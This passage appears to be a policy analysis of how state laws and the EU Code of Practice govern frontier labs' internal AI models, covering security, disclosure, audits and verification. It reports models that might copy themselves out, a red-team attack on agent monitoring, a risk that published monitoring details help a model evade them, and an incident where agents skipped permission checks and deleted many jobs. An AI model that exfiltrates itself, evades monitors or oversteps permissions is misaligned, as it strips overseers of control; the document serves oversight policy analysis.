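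Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful the audits are will depend on what auditors examine. If they only compare a lab's conduct with its framework, a lab that promised very little can pass. They could learn a lot by also asking for records of who opened which checkpoint in the past month.

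A company can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must protect their models against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. They must also tell the EU's AI Office what security measures they use and how they use a model to develop or test other models. They must report a theft of weights within five days, even if it hasn't hurt anyone.

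It is less certain whether the European rules cover a model that never leaves the company. Delaney and colleagues say they arguably do. Kwon and Casper note that the AI Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use and exempts only those developed and used solely for scientific research. A coding agent that staff use every day probably falls outside the exemption, while a model that researchers trained to deceive so they could study deception may fall within it. The Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the company puts it on the market.

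| Law or code | Does it require protection? | Disclosure | A plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Only what the company promises | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Yes, published |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only what the company promises | Much the same, plus registration | Yes, published |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audits | Yes, published |
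| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Yes, including against insiders, at a level the company largely chooses | Reports to the AI Office, including on theft | Yes |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop unsophisticated insiders, so its exclusion of sophisticated ones doesn't necessarily conflict with the Code. The AI Office would have to decide whether that is enough.

### A model that slips past every rule

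Suppose a lab in 2027 gives an unreleased model extra training on biological data to find out how dangerous someone intent on misuse could make it. Forty researchers use the model for a month, and then the lab stores it. If the model were stolen, it could do more harm than anything the lab sells.

In California, the lab's published framework would apply to the weights, and its next summary might mention the risk, but the state couldn't easily tell if the summary had left the model out. In Europe, the lab could argue that the model existed only for research. Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report has to cover an internal model only if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. Danger from biological weapons alone doesn't require the report to cover an internal model, although it is a reason to analyse a public one.

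A lab may disclose such a model voluntarily. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview describes a version without safeguards that the company used in a virology trial. But a less open company could comply with all of these rules without any outsider learning that it had such a model.

### Proposals for internal models

Bearman's proposal to guard riskier internal models more strictly than public ones would cover a model like this. None of the four laws and codes contains such a rule, but a lab could write one into its framework, and California could then enforce it.

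The lab would need an inventory to know which models the stricter rules apply to. Regulators would benefit too, since they have no independent way to find out what a company runs internally. But internal models change constantly, and Kwon and Casper warn that rules written for separate product releases fit badly when staff keep fine-tuning a model and connecting it to other systems. A list of every snapshot would soon be out of date. It would be more practical to list each family of models and add separate entries for any version with weaker safeguards or new dangerous abilities.

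Several researchers have proposed standard reports on internal use. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking labs what an internal model can do, what staff use it for, how the lab guards against misuse and misbehaviour, and who is in charge. For example, a lab would state whether its agents usually work unsupervised for minutes or for days, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees can use the model. They don't ask how many employees can read the weights, which matters more for theft, but Delaney and colleagues do.

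How often labs report matters because some models are internal for only a short time before labs announce them. If a lab reports only on the models it has at the end of each quarter, a model that is internal for six weeks, as Mythos Preview was, has slightly less than an even chance of being reported before it is announced. Charnock and colleagues therefore want new test results after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever a lab starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model.

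### Cost, secrecy and weak checks

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Difficult tests of long tasks take a lot of computing and careful setup, and labs update internal models often, but Charnock and colleagues reply that labs already run most of these tests when they release a model. The state laws also apply mainly to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford a few people to write reports. Meeting a stricter security standard would cost far more than reporting on it.

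The need for secrecy is a more serious problem. Rivals who read that a lab has moved most of its computing to internal work could infer that something important is coming and speed up their own work. A precise account of a lab's monitoring would help a thief avoid it, and might help a misbehaving model do the same if the account ended up in its training data. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries, delaying some facts, and giving the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. This is sensible, but a regulator with files on every lab's weak points would become a target too, and would need to protect those files about as well as the labs protect their models.

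The strongest objection is weak verification, because a false or careless report can be worse than none if it makes people less vigilant. California and New York receive summaries of risk without the evidence behind them, and neither can check them independently. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. They also examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would let the government demand code, data and weights, but it has no penalty for a model that stays inside the company.

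Some labs say they would accept closer inspection. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers should have to test their models for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results. It has also committed to giving independent evaluators deeper access from inside the company, and planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this. An evaluator working inside the company could ask to see how access to a checkpoint works day to day, which a written report cannot show.

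### What outsiders can check now

Anyone can compare successive versions of a lab's promises, but checking whether the lab keeps them is much harder. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show each change, so outsiders could see the insider exclusion widen.

| Claim | Who outside the lab can check it? |
|---|---|
| The lab has a framework, and it covers internal models | Anyone who reads it |
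| The lab has listed all its important internal models | Nobody |
| Its monitoring catches misbehaving agents | Evaluators the lab invites |
| Staff need approval to read weights | Invited reviewers now; perhaps auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Nobody has stolen the weights | Nobody, and the lab itself may not know |

David Rein of METR, an invited evaluator, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. The exercise tested monitoring of AI agents, so it does not show how well the company would notice an employee copying files.

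Otherwise, outsiders mostly depend on what a lab chooses to reveal. One of the most worrying incidents in Anthropic's August report involved an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor automatically monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, but nothing would have been missing if an agent had only read a file in the same way. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

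A company might not fully answer questions from elected officials. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote to the company, then sent a second letter listing the questions Anthropic had not fully answered. These included which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether the company could now confirm that there had been no other incidents.
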